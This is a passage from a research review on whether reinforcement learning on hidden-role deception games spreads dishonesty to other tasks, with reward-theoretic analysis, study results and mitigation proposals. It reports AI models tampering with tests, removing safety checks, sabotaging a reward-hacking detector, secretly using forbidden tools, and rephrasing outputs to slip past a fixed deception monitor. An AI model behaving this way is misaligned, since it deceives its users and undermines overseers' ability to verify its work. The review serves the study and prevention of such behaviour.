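These experiments used imitation, in which every example shows the model exactly what to say. A reward carries much less information, so reinforcement learning might have caused less spread to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested this at OpenAI by training versions of o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or car repair. In many of these areas, the models became significantly misaligned on unrelated questions. The effect was stronger in versions without safety training.

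Another of their experiments is closer to game training, because nobody set out to reward bad behaviour. A model from the o3-mini family was trained on programming tasks with a grader that didn't detect tampering with its tests. By the end, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which checks for malicious or illegal suggestions. But the cheating model was more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal, and to give confident answers to questions that required tools it couldn't use. Such answers became more common in the cheating model during training and less common in the other.

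A game-trained model could follow the same pattern, misleading more readily without making villainous remarks. The AI-LieDar results partly fit this, although outright lying decreased there. An important difference is that a programmer who asks for working code doesn't want the tests changed, whereas the rules of Werewolf call for lying.

The usual tests may also exaggerate how far misalignment spreads. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the original research found a misalignment rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, compared with 20% on the main set. The paper takes this gap as a sign of selection effects, but accepts that the phenomenon is real.

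### Could the rules of the game confine the deception?

A model trained on a game could in principle learn to lie only when its prompt says it is a Werewolf. But the same parameters produce its answers in every situation, so the training may also change its answers in situations it never covered.

Models can tie deception to a role. In Jin and colleagues' records, GPT-4 deceived often as a Werewolf and hardly ever as a Villager. Game training also gives a model many chances to learn that lying helps in some roles and not in others, because the same model plays both sides and often wins on the majority side by sharing what it knows.

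Whether the model believes what it says also seems to matter. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but false answers. As the mathematics answers in the training data became more obviously wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

They then taught the model a false outcome for each of 12 recent news events, in two ways. One set of examples came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the outcome was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. In the first set especially, misalignment was highest where the fine-tuned model still internally represented the true outcome while stating the false one (a correlation of 0.96 across the events).

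That result could be a problem for game training. A Werewolf who says "I am a Villager" can't play well if it believes this, because it has to remember who its partner is and whom to kill. Successful training therefore produces a model that keeps track of the truth while lying, the condition in which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the most spread. But they removed the instructions from their training examples, so their model learned to state falsehoods for no visible reason, whereas in a game the prompt still contains the reason.

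Inoculation prompting keeps such a reason in the prompt by saying during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. On standard questions, this often prevents misalignment from spreading, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it can come back when a later prompt resembles the training prompts, even if that prompt has the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but still present when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning.

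Training on a mix of good and bad examples had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that were for fish contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model had learned to associate the bad behaviour with fish in general, even outside recipes.

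The evidence on framing is more limited for reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) rewarded risky advice and found that, without a countermeasure, misalignment rose almost to the maximum both on that task and on unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting limited the spread but failed in at least one run. Adding a stage of training before reinforcement learning worked more consistently, but only with one of the sets of text the researchers tried.

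Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, show that framing also affects how much bad behaviour a model learns. They trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Larger models exploited these users less when their role was a therapist or life coach, but more when it was a general assistant. Further experiments traced this reversal to features of the set-up, including the role and how openly the prompt revealed which users were easy to please. These results concern behaviour on the training task, so they don't show how far it would spread.

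None of these studies used a model trained on hidden-role games. He and colleagues didn't test their models for emergent misalignment, and no other published study appears to have done so for a model trained to win these games. The argument that dishonesty would spread generally therefore rests on imperfect analogies. Werewolf players have agreed to be lied to, unlike someone who asks for medical advice and can be hurt by a wrong answer.

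I think winning at Werewolf is unlikely to make a model broadly malicious. It seems more plausible that the model stays honest on ordinary questions but becomes more evasive whenever revealing a private fact would hurt its goal. A Werewolf is in that position, and so is a salesperson who knows about the zipper. If this is right, a standard set of factual questions would miss the change, and AI-LieDar found it because its conversations put the model in the same position.

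A test of this idea could give a model three prompts about the same faulty product. The first would contain no reason to hide the fault, the second would add a sales target, and the third would also include several named speakers about to vote on the purchase. Running all three before and after game training would show how closely a situation must resemble the game for the training to increase concealment. A copy trained only on the majority side would again be a useful control.

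## What do these games suggest about other rewards that deception can earn?

Deception learned in a game might spread to other tasks, but a model could also learn it directly from those tasks. An assistant that earns a reward for every sale may gain by misleading a customer, just as a Werewolf gains by misleading villagers. Whether training makes the assistant more deceptive depends on how much reward deception earns compared with honesty.

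### When does an update make deception more likely?

The reinforcement learning methods described so far mostly build on the policy gradient. For a reward R at the end of a rollout, it is

∇J = E[ R Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. The model took action aₜ after reading the text hₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction that makes this action more likely. The sum runs over all the model's actions in the rollout, R weights the whole rollout, and E averages over rollouts from the current model. GRPO replaces R with an advantage, but with either one, the truth of a statement matters only if it affects the reward.

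Suppose that in some position the model sends a deceptive message with probability p and an honest one otherwise, and that these earn D and H on average. If the log-odds of deception, log(p / (1 − p)), were a single adjustable number, the average update would change it in proportion to

p (1 − p) (D − H)

Deception becomes more likely when D is greater than H, at a speed proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model deceives half the time and about 0.001 when it deceives once in a thousand times. It is zero when the model never deceives, because training can't reinforce a message the model never sends.

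When the model has several honest messages to choose from, H is their average, weighted by how often the model uses each one. A lie can therefore spread even if a better honest message exists. Suppose a lie makes up 10% of the model's messages and wins 60% of games, a vague honest remark makes up 89% and wins 40%, and a well-argued honest speech makes up 1% and wins 90%. The average win rate is 42.5%. The model calculates each message's probability from a score, which grows in proportion to the message's current probability times its lead over that average. This product is 0.10 × 0.175 = 0.0175 for the lie and 0.01 × 0.475 = 0.00475 for the speech, so the lie's score initially grows almost four times as fast.

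### What has to be true of the listener and the reward?

As with the hidden player's checkable lie, U and C are the average rewards when the listener believes or catches a lie, and q is the chance of catching it. If the reward also deducts m for a false statement, then

D − H = (1 − q) U + q C − m − H

A hypothetical sales assistant earns a reward of 1 for each bag it sells. Customers buy 70% of the time if they believe the bag has no faults, 30% if they hear about its bad zipper, and 5% if they catch the assistant lying. If they catch a fifth of the lies, lying earns an average reward of 0.57 per customer, 0.27 more than honesty.

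Lying would gain nothing if the assistant earned the same reward whatever the customer did. It would also gain nothing if customers caught more than about 62% of lies, or if each lie reduced the reward by more than 0.27. So an update favours deception only if the listener's response affects the reward, the listener is unable or unlikely to check, and the reward doesn't measure truth well enough to cancel the gain.

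For lying to earn more reward than honesty, there must also be a conflict of interest between speaker and listener. When a tutor's reward is a student's exam score, the student often can't check what the tutor says. But false beliefs lower the score, so U is below H and lying reduces the tutor's reward.

Deducting reward for false statements doesn't penalize evasion. An assistant that avoids mentioning the zipper may sell nearly as many bags as one that lies, and m would be zero.

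### From misled raters to agents

Training on human approval can meet all these conditions at once, because the person who reads the answer also decides the reward. A rater who can't check an answer may approve of a convincing false one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) recounts two findings from 2024. Wen and colleagues found that optimizing for human feedback can teach models to mislead evaluators, and Williams and colleagues found that it can teach them to manipulate vulnerable users.

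Lang and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in the same year. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, build on their result. Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy π, and let J′(π) be the average that an evaluator gives after seeing only part of what the model did. The evaluator overrates the policy by

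Δ(π) = J′(π) − J(π)

Suppose policy B gets the highest ratings, although policy A is truly the best. Then

Δ(B) − Δ(A) ≥ J(A) − J(B)

If A is truly worth 0.8 and B 0.5, the evaluator must overrate B by at least 0.3 more than it overrates A. Deception could cause this, but so could honest mistakes that are hard for the evaluator to see.

Since then, researchers have turned from single answers to agents that take many steps, and from human raters to automatic graders. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a commercial model was asked to write a detector for reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended work. The model wrote a plausible detector but deliberately designed it to miss subtle cases.

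### Predicting when a model will learn to bluff

The comparison of D with H is hard to test in Werewolf because nobody knows in advance how much a lie will earn. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) set the payoffs themselves. In one task, a model must label a Python function "buggy" or "correct". If it chooses "buggy", it gives an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this counterexample. Tests can refute the label "correct" but never prove it.

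The reward pays r for a valid counterexample and b for "correct", with no check. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns b. If the model's counterexamples are valid with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should survive when

pr / b > 1

One of the code models found valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning, so the reward for a counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff.

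Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles in which the model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, two used code, and one used school mathematics problems and let the model answer "I don't know". They call a run collapsed if, at the end, the model gives the honest kind of answer at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

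Some runs with a ratio just below 1 also stayed honest, because training made the model better at honest attempts. On one version of the logic task, both runs at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed, while all four at 0.95 first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, in which the model stays honest if its honest attempts improve enough to earn more reward than bluffing before they become too rare to learn from.

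They tested this explanation with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. The lottery and the real checker gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker's reward rose as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the checker ended honest and two ended in between, while all nine trained with the lottery collapsed.

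The simple comparison leaves out what the model learns from other problems. On a correct function, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it about buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov's full condition for an update to favour honesty is

p̃ r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both answers, and κ is the pull from problems where the unchecked answer is right. One code model trained at a ratio of 1.25 recognized only 26% of buggy functions after 10 steps. When the training contained no correct functions, it recognized 92%, but by step 30 it was calling every correct function buggy. Rewarding counterexamples too highly caused a similar problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct functions.

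Generous rewards early in training can help a model stay honest later. On the harder logic task, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15% honest. Models first trained with rewards only for valid proofs never fell below 67% at that ratio.

A false answer counts as a bluff only if the model has the information to give a better one. To test this on the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, before reinforcement learning. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked provable conclusions above unprovable ones in 92% to 99% of comparisons, but at its original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the unprovable ones as provable. The distinction survived in the models' activations, but these results don't show whether the models still treated their answers as false.

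### Agents whose graders see only part of their work

Li and colleagues trained three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks where the reward could be based on only part of what the agent did. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions and can use a forbidden tool that reveals the answers. In WebShop, it buys products that match a customer's request, and two restricted tools make this easier. In the third task, the agent plays a professional whose private work log records a mistake or a deliberate misdeed. A user who sees only the consequences asks for an explanation.

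The table compares the models before training, after GRPO training for task success, and after training with Li and colleagues' method for reducing deception. Each range covers all three models.

| Measure | Before training | After GRPO for task success | With Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA: used the forbidden tool | 0.1–0.9% | 99.7–100% | 0% |
| SearchQA: passed off its results as ordinary search results | 0–0.1% | 5–15% | 0% |
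| WebShop: restricted tool uses per episode | 1.4–5.2 | 1.0–1.2 | 0 |
| Role-play: deceptive replies, Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 93% | 6% |
| Role-play: deceptive replies, Qwen3-4B | 81% | 77% | 9% |
| Role-play: deceptive replies, Qwen3-8B | 69% | 31% | 7% |

Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks, but only the SearchQA results clearly support this. Even there, the figure measures use of a forbidden tool, which isn't deceptive when done openly. At most 15% of answers disguised where the information came from, though that is still a large increase from 0.1% or less. If the reward depended only on getting the answer right, disguising the source earned nothing extra, which may be why it stayed uncommon.

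SearchQA also shows that a behaviour can be very rare before training and still become dominant. Each update uses 120 questions with five attempts at each, so a model that uses the forbidden tool in 0.1% of attempts produces about one example every two updates.

In the role-play, deception was common from the start, and the only large change was a fall in Qwen3-8B's deception rate to 31%. The reward there came from a model that rated helpfulness and safety and could read the private work log. That model may have detected some of the deception and scored it lower, in which case the reward partly measured truthfulness. The size of the fall is uncertain because the rates varied widely.

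Li and colleagues' method adds a monitor, a second language model that reads the full record of what the agent did. To accuse the agent of deception, the monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour, quote the evidence against it and explain the connection. A third model, the verifier, stays fixed. A program first confirms that the quotations appear in the record, and the verifier then judges whether they support the accusation. The agent's reward becomes

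R − λV

where R is the task reward, V is the verifier's score for the accusation, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In tasks where R is at most 1, a λ above 1 means that a clear, proven deception costs more than the agent can earn by succeeding. The monitor gains from supported accusations and loses from invented ones.

Training updates the monitor before each update of the agent, so the monitor can learn to recognize new disguises. With the same penalties but a frozen monitor, the results were erratic. Agents used the forbidden tool in 25% to 97% of SearchQA questions, and 22% to 97% of their role-play replies were deceptive. Li and colleagues found that agents tried different wordings until one got past a fixed monitor, and training then reinforced that wording.

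With the learning monitor, the agents answered 38% to 47% of SearchQA questions correctly without the forbidden tool, compared with 16% to 33% before training. A smaller monitor with 3 billion parameters worked about as well on Qwen3-8B. But the method relies on a complete record and can't penalize consequences missing from it.

### When rewarding the company's side did not increase lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* provides evidence on the other side. It tests customer-service agents under pressure from a company, for instance to avoid paying a refund the customer is owed. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The study counts lies only when the model answered correctly, so ignorance of the entitlement can't explain a false denial.

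Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of these cases before further training. The researchers then rewarded either the outcome the company preferred or the one the customer was owed. In a separate experiment, they selected conversations by whether GPT-5.1 had found a lie. They tried SFT on the best-scoring conversations and preference fine-tuning with DPO. For the outcome rewards, they also tried GRPO.

| What training favoured | Before | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
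|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's preferred outcome | 51% | 52% | 50% | 53% |
| Outcome owed to the customer | 51% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| Conversations with lies | 47% | 52% | 55% | not tested |
| Conversations without lies | 47% | 45% | 46% | not tested |

Only the drop to 40% was statistically significant. The increase to 55% after DPO on conversations with lies narrowly missed significance, with a 95% interval of −1 to +15 points.

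The set-up probably gave lying little advantage. The agent carried out the final action itself and could deny the refund whether or not the customer believed its excuse, so the listener's response affected the reward only indirectly. Customers could also look up the policy, and they caught 68% of the lies before training, so q was high.

The training may also have been too weak to change much. Only 10% of the original conversations ended with the company's preferred outcome, which left few examples to learn from, and GRPO ran for just 50 small updates. SFT on conversations selected for their lies, which should make a model lie more even without a policy gradient, produced no clear increase. According to the study, different training might raise the rate.

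After SFT on conversations graded for lies, the success rate of lies rose from 41% to 77% when training favoured lies and to 76% when it favoured honesty, so the direction of the reward can't explain the increase. These figures come from conversations without pressure from the company, and the intervals allow for a rise of anywhere from 11 to 63 points. DPO had no clear effect.

A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the lies were more convincing. In most cases, the study counts a lie as successful only if the customer doesn't detect it and the agent then withholds what the customer is owed, so the trained agent may just have followed through on its refusals more often. The study measured detection only in conversations with pressure from the company, and detection hardly changed in those.

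### How closely do the games resemble deployed systems?

Hidden-role games are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. In their model, one player assumes that the other's past moves predict future ones. The other player deceives by using its moves to create a false expectation, like a pool hustler who plays badly until there is money on the table.

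One of their examples amounts to a guessing game. Each round, the first player chooses heads or tails, and the opponent either guesses the choice or sits out for a tiny reward. A correct guess takes a point from the first player, and a wrong guess gives it one. If the first player announces that it will toss a fair coin, it earns nothing on average. But it can do better by alternating, starting with tails, against an opponent that predicts from the counts of past heads and tails. The opponent sits out when the counts are level and guesses tails when tails is ahead, which is when the first player plays heads. After the first two rounds, the first player wins a point every second round for as long as the opponent relies on the counts.

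Ahmadi and colleagues define the deception bonus as how much more a player can earn from the best sequence of moves than from the best fixed strategy the player could announce in advance. They measured it in random games with payoffs between −1 and 1 and found that it was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where both players can gain together. They suggest that moves that benefit both players make deception less valuable.

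Werewolf should not be treated as typical of ordinary assistant work, because an assistant and its user usually want the same thing and deception should therefore earn reward less often. This argument is weaker for sales, bargaining or any task that rewards approval, where the two sides' interests partly conflict.

Another difference is that the rules require a Werewolf to deceive. A programming agent can succeed honestly, and Bottman and Oblomkov's results show that honest behaviour can prevail if honest attempts improve quickly enough. But models can deceive even when no rule requires it, as the bidding agents did. In the customer-service tests, which gave 18 models an incentive but no instruction to lie, GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of cases. A reward that favours lying would have many more lies to reinforce in DeepSeek-V4-Pro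 than in the other two.

The effect of model size is less clear. Most of the trained game players and all the models in these reward experiments were small by current standards. A stronger model may earn more reward from deception because listeners are less likely to catch its lies, but it may also earn more from honest work because it is better at it. We therefore can't tell from the models' small size whether the results overstate or understate the risk. A version of o3-mini did learn to cheat when its grader missed tampering, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models.

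Games also end quickly, whereas a company deals with the same customers repeatedly. A customer who catches a lie may never come back. In the example of the bag, where customers catch a fifth of lies, lying would stop being profitable if each exposed lie lost the company more than 1.35 later sales. The prospect of losing sales restrains the model only if its training reward includes them, and a reward given at the end of each conversation leaves them out.

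Repeated dealings can make deception more profitable. In Ahmadi and colleagues' random games, the deception bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. However, the opponent in those games never notices the pattern, which real customers might, and a deceiver gets no bonus against opponents that use some other learning rules. Deceivers can also exploit trust. Among the 11 customer-service models that lied most, the share of lies that succeeded under company pressure rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. The customers were simulated, and their prompts set how trusting they were, so the figures may not apply to people.

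Finally, developers also reward deployed models for being honest and safe, which the game studies didn't do. Li and colleagues tested something similar by making about half of each training batch general helpfulness and safety prompts. The agents still used the forbidden tool on at least 99.8% of SearchQA questions, whereas penalties in SearchQA itself eliminated its use. The general prompts weren't specifically about honesty or tool use, so training aimed at those might work better. Still, the model could earn rewards for good behaviour on the separate prompts without giving up the reward for using the tool.

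## Can a model be trained to play well and still be kept honest?

A Werewolf who always told the truth would lose almost every game, so no training can make a model both honest and good in that role. But the skills a developer might want from these games, such as spotting liars, combining what different players know and getting a group to act together, are mostly ones the majority side needs.

### Training only the majority side

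The simplest precaution is never to reward the model for winning as a Werewolf, spy or imposter. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues did this when they trained one model to play the whole good side. In nine-player Werewolf against nine unfamiliar models, its lists of suspects had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.64, and other players followed its intended votes 58% to 73% of the time. The part of its reward for influencing others counted only votes against Werewolves, so turning the group against an innocent player did not increase that part.

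Playing for the majority can also encourage openness. He et al. trained both sides, but their largest model, Qwen3-32B, became much more forthcoming as a villager. It stated its own role in 53% of its first-day speeches after reinforcement learning, compared with 18% after imitation learning.

However, the majority side also sometimes gains by deceiving. Among the trained agents already described, a Seer in One Night Ultimate Werewolf made up a story about another player, and crewmates in Among Us invented evidence against the real imposter. A Villager could also falsely claim to be the Seer so that the Werewolves kill it instead of the real Seer. In Spyfall, the majority has to hide the location from the spy, so learning to play well involves practicing concealment. The share of Qwen3-4B's majority speeches that named the location fell from 38% before training to 3% by the end.

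Majority players can also gain by exaggerating how sure they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a villager is 60% sure player 3 is a Werewolf. If it admits its doubts, the vote splits and removes a Werewolf 40% of the time. If it claims to be certain, everyone votes for player 3 and the group removes a Werewolf 60% of the time. A reward for winning favours the false claim of certainty, even though it removes an innocent player the other 40% of the time.

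The reward that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues used for the good side doesn't prevent any of this, because it has no term for whether a statement is true. The only speech it penalizes, apart from badly formatted output, is forbidden disclosure of private information.

A model trained only on the majority side could still play a Werewolf if prompted to, and it would carry over whatever it had learned about persuading a group. I expect such a model to deceive less than one rewarded on both sides, but none of the training studies has compared the two.

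### Separating accuracy, influence and value

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues suggest judging a social agent on at least three things: whether it understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a goal the group ought to want. They warn that rewarding only the effect could produce effective but misaligned influence. For example, an agent rewarded for agreement could learn to conform, and one rewarded for finishing a task could learn to dominate the discussion or hide its uncertainty. As an example of a better target, they describe a tutor rewarded for identifying a student's misconception and then giving an explanation that leads to a correct answer.

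How a designer combines the three scores matters. Let A be the accuracy of the speaker's beliefs, E its effect on the listeners, and V the value of that effect, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a confused but persuasive villager has A = 0.2 and E = 1, and turns everyone against an innocent player, so V = 0. A better-informed villager has A = 0.8 and E = 0.3, and moves a few votes towards a Werewolf, so V = 1. Adding accuracy and effect gives the confused villager the higher reward, 1.2 against 1.1. Counting the effect only when it is valuable reverses this:

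R = A + E × V

The confused villager now earns 0.2 and the other still earns 1.1. The good-side reward in Werewolf already works roughly like this. But the matching reward for the hidden side increases when that side misdirects the villagers, so V would measure what is good for the Werewolves. The formula discourages deception only if V reflects the interests of the people being influenced.

It also leaves room for invented evidence, which earned Blue three times as much as an honest suspicion in the earlier Among Us example. The game program knows who was in which room, so it could deduct a penalty m for a false sighting. If Blue believes with probability p that Red is the imposter, honesty pays better when

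0.9p − 0.3 − m < 0.3p − 0.1, or m > 0.6p − 0.2

The right-hand side is never more than 0.4, so a penalty above 0.4 would make honesty the better strategy however sure Blue is. If the program recognized only half of the false sightings, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8.

A penalty on factual lies would not affect a vague statement like "Red seems suspicious". It could also push a hidden player further towards framing, which He and colleagues saw increase even without such a penalty.

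### Penalizing false beliefs

Another approach is to penalize the model based on what the listener ends up believing, whatever the wording. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a model playing a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house. The seller knows the house's features, and after each message a separate language model estimates what the buyer believes about them.

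Let φᵢ be 1 if the house has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the buyer's probability that it does. After n messages from the seller, the score, called belief misalignment, is

(1/n) [ Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(after)| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(before)| ]

A positive score means the conversation left the buyer further from the truth. As a penalty, the score resembles the speaking reward for crewmates in Among Us, but it covers several facts at once.

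Suppose the house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer initially gives each a 50% chance. The buyer's total error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The seller then sends a message falsely saying there is a garage, which raises the buyer's belief in it to 90%. The error is now 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the score is +0.4. If the same message also truthfully mentions the garden and raises that belief to 90%, the error is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and the score is zero, because the true statement offsets the lie.

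A seller can also avoid the penalty by staying silent. A customer who already assumes that a bag is sound, and isn't told about its bad zipper, is no further from the truth than before. The score therefore catches misleading hints that a count of false statements would miss, but it doesn't require the seller to disclose a fault.

Belief misalignment matched human judgment fairly well. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The best of the four older measures reached 0.74.

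Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 9,700 pairs of dialogue from the house task and tested it on 2,400. Their most successful method was PPO.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Base model after SFT on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Base model after PPO against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

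The reported reduction of 77.6% compares PPO with the instruction-tuned version, and the reduction is 74% compared with the base model that PPO started from. Abdulhai and colleagues say that task performance did not suffer significantly, but the task reward fell by almost a quarter. Imitating filtered dialogues reduced misalignment by 40% with no loss of task reward, so it may be the better choice for some uses. Asking a model to be honest was unreliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama told to be truthful scored 0.75, worse than any model in the table.

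The percentages may not show how much deception fell. The formula can give negative values, but the published scores run from 0 to 1, so they appear to have been rescaled. If 0.5 now means no change in the buyer's beliefs, the base model was already leaving buyers slightly better informed, and a 74% reduction wouldn't mean 74% less deception. The comparison also uses the same measure that PPO trained the seller on, so the seller may have partly learned to get good scores from the model that estimates the buyer's beliefs.

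The training shows that a reward can push a persuasive model towards leaving its listeners with accurate beliefs. A developer couldn't use the same penalty on a model playing a Werewolf, because the best way to avoid it would be to confess. But the developer could add it to sales or customer-service conversations after game training. In experiments by Li and colleagues, penalties worked in the task that rewarded deception, but general safety prompts did not. This suggests that the penalty would need to cover those conversations directly.

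### Correcting a model after training

A developer can also leave the training unchanged and correct the finished model. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in a game that assigns nobody a deceptive role. Four players choose among four rooms, three of which contain food. A player alone in a food room gets 2 points, two players who share one get 1 point each, and larger groups get nothing. Players who choose the fourth room, the "death room", lose a point. One player secretly knows which room that is.

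Eight frontier models played as the informed player and behaved deceptively in 73% of games, counting silence as well as lies. Some deceived in every game, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in only 6%.

For the corrections, Casey and colleagues used a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The first method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activations while it writes. Researchers first find a direction v along which the activations differ between honest and dishonest answers. For selected tokens, the method then moves the activation h to a chosen position along that direction. If v has length 1, this amounts to

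h′ = h + (μ + ασ − h·v) v

Here h·v is the activation's current position, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for honest training examples, and α sets how far beyond that mean to move the activation.

The second method, adversarial honesty training, fine-tunes a small add-on to the model towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones. Training repeatedly alters the input to make honesty harder, so that the model's honesty doesn't depend on one wording. Each row below covers 49 games.

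| Version of the informed player | Deceptive | Had a food room to itself | Another player entered the death room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86% | 80% | 92% |
| Steering, α = 12 | 35% | 71% | 69% |
| Steering, α = 24 | 4% | 35% | 12% |
| Steering, α = 36 | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Adversarial honesty training | 6% | 37% | 22% |

With no deceptive games out of 49, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Even so, both methods greatly reduced deception, and the informed player clearly did worse when honest. This is partly because of the rules. If all four players avoid the death room, they have to fit into three food rooms, so at most two of them can be alone. Casey and colleagues add that the other players ran faster and could act on a warning before the informed player had claimed a room.

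Honest warnings also had to be convincing to be useful. Thirty-seven percent of the other players voiced doubts about the honesty-trained model's warnings, compared with only 4% for the most strongly steered model, whose warnings were longer.

Changing what the players knew had a large effect without any change to the models. Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew the death room, which meant that player could be questioned about it. Deception then collapsed in six of the eight frontier models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero. But a few models lied more openly. Games classified as outright false statements rose from 1 to 42 out of 392, and nearly all of these were denials by players who had been asked whether they knew.

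According to Casey and colleagues, earlier work found that both correction methods also suppressed deception by imposters in Among Us. That result is useful for testing the methods, but an imposter who stops deceiving will usually lose. It might be more practical to leave the correction off during games and switch it on for everything else. Nobody has shown that this works for a model trained to win by deceiving. The Qwen model in *Four Bridges* had no such training, and reinforcement learning could strengthen habits that the honesty direction doesn't capture.

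### Reading deception from activations

A model's activations can also be used to detect deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on examples in which a model was told to be honest or dishonest, then applied them to Among Us. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95, even when applied only to the statement and not to the reasoning before it. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive statement higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Two internal features found by another method also detected deception well, but adjusting them did not make the model lie less.

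A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm if deception is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive statements and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 40% of a hidden player's statements are deceptive, 86% of the flags are correct. If an assistant deceives in 1% of its statements, only about 8% of the flags are correct, so people reviewing the flags would mostly be checking honest statements.

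Training on the game could make this worse. The players in that study had not been trained to win Among Us, so the result doesn't show that the probes would work on a model that had. A developer would probably need to recalibrate a deception probe during training, since the original cutoff of Bottman and Oblomkov's probe became unreliable in models that had learned to bluff. If the developer also added the probe's score to the reward, the model might learn to deceive in ways the probe misses, as Li and colleagues' agents did with a fixed monitor.

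He and colleagues recommend tracking deception both inside and outside the game whenever anyone applies this kind of training beyond research. For a probe, that would mean testing whether it separates an imposter's lies from the same imposter's honest remarks, then repeating the test on assistant conversations.

### Should researchers train and release such agents?

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) argue that researchers should train deceptive models under controlled conditions. Capable models already deceive without being trained to, so banning the research wouldn't remove the problem. People who have never built a deceptive system will also struggle to detect one. The paper adds that players could benefit from practising how to resist manipulation when little is at stake.

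But they acknowledge that methods for building false trust in a game can also serve fraud or political manipulation. *Four Bridges* also weakens the case for training, because it produced plenty of deception in unmodified models. Casey and colleagues point out that models deliberately trained to be dishonest may differ from ordinary ones, so a detector that works on them could fail on ordinary models. Still, finding out what a reward for winning does to deception requires training a model and comparing it with the original.

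The law leaves the decision largely to researchers. The European Union's AI Act prohibits releasing systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but Starace and colleagues note that it exempts research before a system reaches the market. They propose filling the gap with four risk levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes:

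- Level 1 covers deception that researchers reveal at once or that can't leave the game. It requires ordinary ethics approval and documentation.
- Level 2 covers recoverable harm in limited settings. Researchers must restrict and log access to the code, discuss misuse, and describe sensitive methods only in general terms.
- Level 3 covers significant or lasting harm. Researchers must develop detection and countermeasures alongside the deceptive system, and get an outside review before publishing.
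- Level 4 covers irreversible harm or systems built to evade detection. It adds notice to regulators and independent security audits.

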